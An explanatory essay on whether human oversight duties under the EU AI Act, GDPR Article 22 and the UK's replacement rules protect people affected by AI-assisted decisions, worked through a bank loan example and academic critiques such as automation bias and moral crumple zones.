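# Whether human oversight duties placed on the users of AI systems protect fundamental rights

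## What the law asks of the people who oversee AI systems

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system while it is in use and can intervene. Many laws let organisations use AI to inform decisions about jobs, loans, benefits, policing or asylum only if someone does this. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, sets out this requirement in detail. Oversight under the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Much of the practical work falls to the organisations that use AI, which assign it to individual employees.

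In lending, for example, a software company might develop a system that estimates whether applicants will repay, and sell it under its own name. The Act calls this company the provider. A bank that buys the system and uses it in its lending business is the deployer (the 2021 draft of the Act had "user"). A loan officer at the bank sees that the system recommends refusing an application. If the bank has given her the task of monitoring the system and, where needed, overriding or stopping it, she is the overseer. The applicant is the affected person.

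Several of the applicant's rights depend on what happens next. If the system scores women lower than men with the same finances, a refusal may breach the right to non-discrimination. Data protection law applies because the score uses personal data. A fair procedure would give the applicant a chance to be heard and a decision that considers her circumstances. This matters most when a public authority decides, as in asylum cases. If the refusal was wrong, she also needs an effective remedy from someone with the power to correct it. The notes in *Article 14*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated edition of the text, list non-discrimination, data protection and the right to an effective remedy and fair trial among the fundamental rights that the Act protects.

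The oversight duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, hiring, policing and asylum. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, notes. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal analysis of the oversight rules, cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

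### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 mainly binds providers. In the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires them to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when a system is used as intended or misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. This matters particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Because paragraph 2 sets an aim rather than guaranteeing a result, a wrongful refusal that the loan officer misses would not by itself show that anyone had broken Article 14.

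The provider can build oversight measures into the system, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in such a form that overseers are able to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
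- interpret that output correctly, with the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Only the fourth ability can change the applicant's result, and the loan officer needs the other four to use it well. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five. Article 14 lists these abilities but has no rule on when an overseer must override the system's output.

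The tendency in the second item is automation bias, which psychologists studied in aviation and other fields long before the Act. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) summarises research that divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. For example, the loan officer refuses an application because the system recommends refusal, even though the payslips in the file support approving it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

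Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they found nothing in the legislative history to explain why legislators chose this one. A provider concerned only with automation bias has a reason to design the system so that overseers doubt it too much. This can harm people, for example when an officer rejects an applicant whom the system correctly recommended approving. Laux and Ruschemeier also offer a more favourable reading, in which legislators accepted some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands.

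How much a provider must do about automation bias is uncertain. The text requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to print a warning. They argue that, because paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, a provider should have to take measures that make the bias less likely and check that those measures work. This argument fits the wording, but the bias would be hard to prove, because a single wrong decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it. They therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of oversight, for example time stamps that show how long an overseer spent on each file.

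Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check where the affected person has the most to lose.

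### Article 26: what the deployer must organise

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article doesn't define these terms. For the bank, competence and training concern what the loan officer knows about lending and about the system, and authority concerns whether she may approve a loan that the system recommends rejecting. Support could mean enough time for each file, or a specialist to call. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the head of an EU law), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy".

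Beyond this, deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when carrying out the measures the provider has identified. Their choices affect many of the causes of automation bias, which, according to the psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier review, include tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and accountability for outcomes, as well as screen design. The bank controls most of these, but the Act explicitly mentions automation bias only in an article about providers. Laux and Ruschemeier call this an asymmetry and would correct it by reading the two articles together, so that "necessary" training and support include whatever the deployer can do to make overseers aware of the bias.

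The table sets out who owes what, with the loan as the example.

| Who | Duty under Articles 14 and 26 | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system for effective oversight; build in measures or identify them for the deployer | The software company includes an override function and explains how to read a score |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions for use; assign competent, trained, authorised and supported overseers | The bank chooses and trains its loan officers and lets them depart from the recommendation |
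| Deployer | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | The bank checks the customer data that it feeds into the system |
| Deployer | Monitor the system; if its use may present a risk, inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use | The bank stops using the system when it has reason to think the scores discriminate |
| Deployer | Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | The bank can later trace what the system recommended |
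| Deployer | Inform affected persons that they are subject to the use of the system | The bank tells the applicant |
| Overseer | None | The loan officer answers to the bank, under her contract |

Both articles address organisations, so they impose no duty on the loan officer personally and give her no claim against an employer who leaves her without the time or authority to oversee the system. The applicant receives information under Article 26, but any rights to an explanation, to complain or to human intervention come from other provisions.

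Some deployers have additional or lighter duties. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Public authorities must register their use, and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Police who search recorded images for a suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. The initial identification of a potential suspect on the basis of verifiable facts is exempt. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of such a search. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the duty to monitor the system by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law, but this does not fulfil their duty to assign competent overseers.

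### When the duties apply

None of these duties binds the bank yet. The Act was originally due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, and accounts written before that summer still give that date. A few days before it, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 113 to delay the part of the Act that contains Articles 14 and 26. That part now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit, hiring, policing and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in the products covered by Annex I. The legislators said they delayed it because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. They did not change the wording of the two articles.

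The Omnibus also softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which, unlike Articles 14 and 26, has applied since February 2025. The duty used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now only "take measures to support" its development, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Until December 2027, this softer duty is the AI Act's main requirement for how the bank trains its loan officer.

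The other change concerns systems already on the market. If a provider markets a high-risk system before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. The legislators explained that this exemption applies to the type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one copy of a scoring system, later copies of the unchanged model are also exempt. A bank could therefore start using the system in 2029 and owe no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. Systems for private lending and hiring have no such end date, so the oversight duties may reach old ones slowly or never.

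### Article 22 of the GDPR and the human in the loop

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies to the loan. Since 2018 it has given people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

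Article 22 of the GDPR gives special protection only against solely automated decisions, so it does not apply if the loan officer genuinely decides. The AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of every high-risk system, however large or small a part people play in individual decisions.

The difference matches the one between having a human in the loop and having human oversight, which writers on AI often conflate. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. Human oversight is broader and includes a person monitoring a system that decides by itself. Suppose the bank lets the system refuse small loans automatically while an employee checks the refusal rates every week and can halt the system. That may satisfy Article 14, but no human is in the loop, and each refusal is a solely automated decision under the GDPR. If a loan officer must instead confirm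 every refusal and does so without reading them, a human is formally in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. The two-person check for biometric matches is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human in the loop.

A weakness of Article 22 is that it gives organisations that want to escape the rule a reason to add a nominal reviewer, like the officer who confirms everything unread. European data protection regulators addressed this in 2018 guidance, which Green quotes. Under that guidance, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the article in a case about credit scores.

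In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second law with a similar name, the Digital Omnibus, which would change Article 22 (the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* page tracks its progress). EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft in the member states' discussions then left the change out.

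### The British replacement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR after it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy).

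A British bank may now let a system refuse a loan with nobody involved, provided that it gives the applicant information about the decision and enables her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A stricter rule still applies to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. These may be solely automated only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and either a contract requires the automation or a law requires or authorises it. For most loans, then, the law no longer pushes the bank to involve a person before the decision, only afterwards if the applicant asks. The contrast with the EU is smaller than the regulator's phrase suggests, since the GDPR also permits automated refusals that are necessary for a contract, but an EU bank has to show that it meets an exception.

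Under the British text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, but the text leaves open what counts as "meaningful". Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. A minister may also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement. The same statute sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rule if the process gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, whether or not anyone uses it.

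The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance released for consultation in March, is meant to help organisations tell whether the human involvement in their decisions is meaningful. They seem to need the help, since the ICO (2026) reports evidence in its impact assessment for the draft that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Oversight rules elsewhere

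Similar rules exist outside Europe. Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world for a 2022 article, all of which require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American tools that score people for risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Green looked for the central principle of each document. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, which is close to the idea of a human in the loop.

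Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict solely automated decisions as the GDPR does. Kenya, South Africa, Argentina and Mauritius prohibit such decisions by default. Brazil, Québec, Uganda and Bahrain permit them and protect the person afterwards, and the UK has since moved closer to this model. Another 14 documents emphasise human discretion, meaning that a professional is free to disagree with the algorithm's advice. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, and its officials emphasise that supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to investigate. The remaining seven documents require human input to be "meaningful". Green includes the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act in this last group.

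The counts are better evidence of how legislators and agencies phrase the requirement than of how common each version is. All ten documents on the American tools are in the discretion group, which would shrink from 14 to four without them.

Two of the North American rules in the survey go further than the AI Act in requiring a person to act on individual decisions. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in the 2021 version that Green read, requires federal agencies to include specific points of human intervention in decisions with a high or very high impact, and a human must make the final decision. A 2020 Washington State law lets state and local agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review".

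None of the seven documents that call for meaningful input defines "meaningful" precisely. Green identifies three elements in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's output. Articles 14 and 26 contain requirements close to the first two. For the third, they require that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias, but they do not require her to look at anything beyond the system's output before accepting it.

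## Arguments over whether the duty empowers the overseer or the affected person

Supporters of the duty argue that the loan officer, unlike the system, can notice facts that the score leaves out, refuse to follow the recommendation, listen to the applicant and answer for the result. If she can do all this in practice, the duty gives her real influence over the decision and gives the applicant someone to turn to. Critics reply that the duty leaves both women with little power, and some argue that it makes them worse off.

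### What a person can add to a decision

The argument from context starts with an old conflict in public administration. Judges, social workers and other officials who deal directly with the public have to apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to each person's circumstances. Green explains that governments adopt algorithms partly in the hope of more consistent decisions. But an algorithm follows rules fixed in advance, so unlike a person, it cannot adapt to a case its designers did not foresee.

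In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) give the example of a student who keeps failing exams. The teacher talks to the student, learns that they have a learning disability or have to care for siblings, and extends the deadlines. A system that applied the same standard to every student would penalise this one. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi call the teacher's contribution empathy and treat it as part of fairness. The example depends on the teacher talking to the student, because an overseer who sees only a score and a file knows little more about the person than the system does.

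A person can also refuse an output that looks wrong. Corrêa and colleagues give the example of border police, who review an AI analysis of airline booking data before they investigate a passenger, because the analysis yields only probabilities. They acknowledge that officers may trust the system too much, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but still consider the extra check preferable from a regulator's point of view. How much this check protects passengers depends on how often officers catch errors.

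The argument from responsibility is that someone else must answer for what an AI system does, because the system cannot compensate a victim or be deterred by a penalty. This is true, but it doesn't show that the responsible party should be the employee overseeing the system. A bank can pay compensation and can be deterred by a fine. Corrêa and colleagues write of "individuals or legal entities" that can bear liability, so their argument would also support holding the bank responsible rather than the loan officer.

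Arguments from dignity and autonomy do not depend on the overseer making better decisions. Green cites studies in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and philosophical work holding that decisions involving ethical judgement require a human being. He also accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. The dignity argument could justify involving a person even where the system is more accurate, but only if that person considers the case. A loan officer who confirms a refusal without reading the case appears to have made a decision but has not treated the applicant with respect.

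Autonomy here means self-determination. Corrêa and colleagues find it used to justify human oversight throughout the academic literature and in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, but the AI Act doesn't name autonomy among the aims of oversight. It is also unclear whose autonomy the overseer would protect. When the loan officer overrides the system, a human makes the decision, but that human works for the bank. The applicant gains control over her own affairs only if the officer takes account of what she says.

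Leiden University's *Human in the loop* reports that Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, distinguishes three roles an overseer might have. In an output-oriented role, the overseer aims to improve the result, for example by correcting a wrong score. In a process-oriented role, the overseer gives the affected person a fair procedure. In an accountability-oriented role, the overseer answers for the decision. Fink argues that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and match tasks that people do well. She thinks people are not good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but can provide the "ear" to which affected people are entitled.

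The abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act concern understanding the system, interpreting its output, and overriding or stopping it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the overseer to meet the applicant, read her objections or give her reasons. The Act therefore demands most from the overseer in the output-oriented role, which Fink thinks suits people least.

### Responsibility without control

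Fink also warns that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without the understanding or time to influence them, which she describes as setting the human up for failure. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation and the organisations behind it.

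*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to oversight under the AI Act. Its example is a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with some independence. She approves freezes based on an attribute the system inferred. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 96 seconds for each proposal. The book treats her approvals as evidence that the design of the oversight failed. It argues for correcting the reasoning at the stage where the inferred attribute entered, before any proposal reaches her.

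An organisation that appoints a reviewer remains legally responsible. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes whoever decides how to use personal data accountable for complying with the regulation's principles. But according to the same book, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews its actions. An employer can also blame a reviewer without going to court, for example by issuing a warning or dismissing them.

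Fink has a similar worry about Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports her warning that the overseer could become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically prevent, and that organisations could weaken other safeguards as they intensify oversight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses theoretical computer science to analyse human-in-the-loop arrangements. It finds that they involve many technical design decisions and often fail for reasons outside the human's control. It urges lawmakers to consider the design when they assign responsibility, to avoid "scapegoating" the human.

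Part of the difficulty is that the Act focuses on providers. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this focus to European product safety law, which mainly regulates those who put products on the market. A toy manufacturer can remove a sharp edge before the toy leaves the factory, but automation bias arises later, at the deployer's workplace. The provider can improve the screen and the instructions, but it cannot give the loan officer fewer files or a quieter office. It also cannot choose whom the bank appoints, although testing candidates for susceptibility to bias is a common remedy for other biases.

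Article 14 mentions only awareness, which some of these measures do not involve. A lighter workload may make the loan officer less prone to automation bias without teaching her anything about it. So even if Article 26 obliges the bank to make her aware of the bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue, it might not oblige the bank to give her fewer files.

The division can also leave the overseer with two conflicting standards. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider states that it selects candidates from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Suppose ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider it fair, since one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU non-discrimination law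 may not settle the matter, because it has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the overseer must follow the law, not the provider's threshold. This is better for the candidates' rights, but it requires an employee to make a legal judgement that the provider, the employer and a court might all disagree with.

Corrêa and colleagues call the appointed overseer the "last and weakest link in the oversight chain". The provider identifies the oversight measures without seeing the workplace, and the Act largely treats the deployer as someone who carries them out. For example, an employer might want its staff to assess a candidate before seeing the system's recommendation, but find that the software always displays the recommendation first. Providers can learn of such problems through the monitoring they must do after sale. However, the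 Act does not require the provider and deployer to work out the oversight arrangements together before first use, and it does not guarantee the overseer a minimum time for a decision.

### The reply that providers share the duty

A defender of the Act can answer that the loan officer is one safeguard among several, and that two organisations have to make her work possible. Article 14 first binds the provider, which risks a substantial fine if it breaches the duty. The deployer then has to appoint someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

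*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the roles people play in running AI systems, counts someone as an overseer only if she has been systematically prepared to monitor the system and can intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An employee who clicks "approve" on every decision without using her judgement does not qualify. If this definition is correct, an organisation that creates a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system she has little control over, has failed to provide the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act demands. The paper adds that a well-prepared person who steps in when necessary may protect people better than the involvement in each decision that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require.

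This is a convincing reading of "effectively" in Article 14. But it helps the loan officer only if someone checks whether she has what she needs, and the Act leaves most of that checking to the companies. Smuha and Yeung explain in *The European Union's AI Act* that providers of most systems listed in Annex III may assess their own compliance and start selling without independent verification. The main exception is certain biometric systems. Smuha and Yeung cite a study of toy safety over two years, which found that recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. Recalls also depend on how actively the authorities look for dangerous toys, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of self-certification. Still, an interface that encourages people to stop thinking is harder to detect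 than a sharp edge on a toy.

The deployer's share of the duty is uncertain too. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the obligation to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and the monitoring duty in Article 26 requires only passive observation and suspension when risks arise. Laux and Ruschemeier would demand more of deployers, but concede that it is unclear how to separate a provider's breach of Article 14 from a deployer's breach of Article 26. After a failure, the bank could blame the software while the software company blamed the bank's working conditions. The loan officer has no claim under the Act against either company, and so could not force them to settle beforehand who is responsible for what.

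### What the affected person can demand

The AI Act gives a loan applicant no rights against the loan officer, so the applicant cannot insist on speaking to the officer or require her to reconsider. The applicant does have rights against the bank and can alert an authority, but the Commission's 2021 draft provided for neither. Smuha and Yeung criticise that draft for imposing obligations on providers and, to a lesser extent, on the organisations it called "users", while giving no rights to the people subjected to the systems. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed remedies for these people, along with assessments of the effects on fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), says that it successfully called for a right to an explanation.

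The final text partly addresses the complaint about missing rights. It contains a right to complain and a right to an explanation, and some deployers, chiefly public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Smuha and Yeung expect this assessment to become a box-ticking exercise, because the Act provides for an automated tool to simplify it. They also find that the flaws in the draft's enforcement system remain. Another early criticism was that the draft described oversight in technical terms and did not explicitly cover how the deployer should organise it. Corrêa and colleagues make the same criticism of the final Article 14.

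According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a Parliament opinion warned that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective. It cited experiments in which such arrangements gave AI more autonomy than its designers intended. The warning is weaker in the final Act, whose recitals no longer contain this passage.

Article 86 entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant refused a loan could meet these conditions. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device would often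 have no such right, because those devices usually fall under Annex I. Systems for critical infrastructure are also excluded, and EU or national law can create further exceptions.

The bank could satisfy Article 86 without letting the applicant speak to the loan officer. It is not clear from the wording whether the bank must also disclose how long the officer spent on the file or how often officers override the system. These facts would help an applicant show that the oversight was nominal. BEUC argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively, but Article 86 itself gives them no power to have a decision changed.

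The right to an explanation starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but that date was set before the Digital Omnibus postponed the part of the Act containing Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different part, so the applicant may be able to ask for an explanation before the bank has to appoint a competent overseer. Deployers could object that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

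Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Organisations may also complain, so a consumer group could do so even if no applicant wanted to. But the complaint must concern an infringement, and wrongly refusing an applicant is not necessarily one. Article 85, as reproduced in EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties*, requires the authority to take complaints "into account" in its market surveillance. The authority can investigate a provider and have a system withdrawn, which could protect future applicants. But Article 85 doesn't entitle an applicant who was wrongly refused to a new decision or compensation.

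The legislators' explanation is that people can obtain remedies elsewhere. *Recital 170* states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems adversely affect. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) is similarly favourable, describing complaints and explanations as "closing the loop from oversight to redress". This overstates what the two rights achieve. An explanation might give an applicant evidence for a discrimination claim, but she would still have to bring that claim under another law and persuade a court.

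The right to human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR comes closest to a right to an overseer. The article's safeguards let the applicant put her case to a person, which resembles the "ear" that Fink has in mind. But they apply only to decisions that are solely automated and either necessary for a contract or based on consent. If a law authorises the automation instead, as it might for a public authority, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

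Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a loan applicant can require someone to listen to her if the bank's system refused the loan by itself, but not if a loan officer was meaningfully involved. Nothing in the AI Act requires that officer to have listened to her. Employment law, banking law or the rules that bind public authorities may require it.

Other rules besides Article 22 can also reward the use of a nominal reviewer. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same problem in the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to help victims of AI claim compensation, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role. The paper goes too far in suggesting that human involvement removes all protection under the GDPR, since the regulation's general rules apply to any processing of personal data. The Court of Justice has also made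 it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer. Laux and Ruschemeier read its ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA to mean that an automated score can itself count as the decision if it decisively determines what happens next, even when an employee has real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply with both articles of the AI Act and still owe the applicant her rights under Article 22.

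Even where people have a right to human intervention, using it takes effort. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey grant this right after an automated decision. Green objects that they put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom will not know about the right or be able to use it. The remedy can also be slow, so someone who loses a benefit by mistake may fall behind on rent before the review begins. Even then, the reviewer has the same difficulty judging the system's output as an overseer would have had at the start.

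### An overseer on the deployer's payroll

All of this assumes that the person who intervenes is willing to side with the applicant. The loan officer works for the bank, which sets her targets and can promote or dismiss her. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer bears the cost when an overseer wrongly corrects the system. If the officer approves a loan against the recommendation and the borrower defaults, the bank loses money and knows whose decision it was. If she wrongly confirms a refusal, most of the loss falls on the applicant, and the bank may never find out. Even an officer who is neither biased nor timid can learn that wrongly confirming a refusal is safer for her than wrongly approving a loan.

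The conflict is greater when the applicant asks for a review, because a second employee must decide whether their employer was wrong. Article 22(3) leaves this review with the organisation that made the decision. In a public authority, the reviewer may also worry that one successful objection will lead to thousands of others about the same system.

Internal review can, however, spare people the need to go to court. An employee can correct an obvious error the same afternoon, at no cost to the applicant, while a court case may take years. Clear rules would help an employee who wants to disagree with the system. In a ruling on airline passenger data, which Corrêa and colleagues discuss, the Court of Justice required member states to give the officials who review individual matches "clear and precise rules" for guidance and support. An official can cite such rules to a manager who wants faster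 results. But the rules do not make the official independent, and the right to an effective remedy under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent tribunal, so an employee's review cannot replace a court's.

### Whether oversight makes flawed systems acceptable

Green's more fundamental objection is that oversight rules can harm affected people even when everyone follows them. He starts from the empirical claim that people cannot reliably correct algorithms. Policymakers nevertheless accept risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them. Agencies can then adopt systems they would otherwise have had to improve or reject, and the public has a false sense of security. When such a system causes harm, the frontline employee gets the blame, although senior officials and vendors chose the system and set the conditions for its use.

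Green supports this by considering why an agency might want its staff to override an algorithm. If they need to override it often because it makes many mistakes, he argues, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it. If the algorithm ignores something the decision must consider, such as a defendant's family circumstances, the agency should add the missing factor or, if it cannot, stop using the algorithm. Relying on overrides leaves the fault in place and leaves employees to compensate for it case by case. Green finds the same weakness in a 2016 ruling that let Wisconsin judges consider risk scores in sentencing if the scores did not determine the sentence. A score can improve a sentence only by influencing it, so there is no reason to use one that changes nothing.

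Green's dilemma is too strict in one respect, because some relevant facts are rare or hard to record and no designer could include them all. If a system handles ordinary cases well, its designers might reasonably leave the unusual ones to a person. Green would answer that people don't reliably combine an algorithm's advice with other considerations, so the dilemma depends on his first claim, which is empirical.

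Green observes that organisations can use human oversight to take credit for an algorithm's successes while blaming staff for its failures. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when the public raised concerns, the service described it as a mere "second opinion" that a human would review. Green says police leaders in Detroit blamed staff in this way after a wrongful arrest. He also believes that oversight would weaken leaders' accountability even if it worked well as quality control. That is harder to accept, because an employee who had the time, information and authority to prevent a harm, but ignored it, would deserve some of the blame.

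In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of psychological research, reports strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that oversight reduces the risks. In the studies, members of the public and people affected by AI decisions feel more comfortable when a human takes part. These findings support the part of Green's argument about a false sense of security. They do not show that oversight laws have led agencies to buy worse systems, which would require comparing similar agencies with and without such laws.

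The AI Act's defenders have a better answer to Green than the governments in most of his examples. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Oversight addresses the risks that remain, and does not by itself make a flawed system permissible. TechDispatch (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, states that adding a human does not inherently ensure better outcomes and should not "deflect accountability for the system's decisions".

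Yet one provision of the Act works much as Green predicts. Article 6(3) exempts some systems listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules, including certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The provider decides whether its system qualifies and needs no prior approval from an authority. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still rely too much on a system meant only to support their decisions, and that the exemption sets no standards for the human reviewer. If the provider claims the exemption, Article 14 and the rules on data and accuracy don't apply, so the promise of human review can remove the safeguards that defenders cite against Green.

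Corrêa and colleagues share many of Green's doubts and agree that oversight can't solve every problem, but they still consider it a crucial part of AI governance. They disagree with Green less than it seems, because he does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone either. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they rely on anyone to oversee it. If the bank's scoring system would be unacceptable without a loan officer, he would ask for evidence that her presence makes it acceptable.

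## What an overseer would need in order to prevent a rights violation

To prevent a wrongful refusal, the loan officer has to notice that the recommendation is wrong, be able to change it, and want to. Researchers in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science have tried to define these requirements more precisely. Their analysis can identify the conditions oversight needs to work, but experiments and records of use are needed to find out how often real banks and public offices meet them.

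### Four conditions and three markers

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take reducing risk as the main aim of oversight. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A loan officer has it if the applicant gets the loan once she approves it. She lacks it if the software records her override but the bank ignores it. Sterz and colleagues would call such an override a "pseudo-option". An unattractive option is still a real one, so she keeps her causal power even if her manager disapproves of overrides.

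Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see what is going wrong and what would help. This knowledge need not be perfect, but it can include social and legal knowledge. If the score penalises career breaks, the officer has to know this and see why it could disadvantage women. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides epistemic access into three requirements. The relevant information must be available to the overseer, she must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. A payslip in a database she can't open is not available to her. If she sees the payslip but wrongly assumes the system has already taken it into account, she has misinterpreted it.

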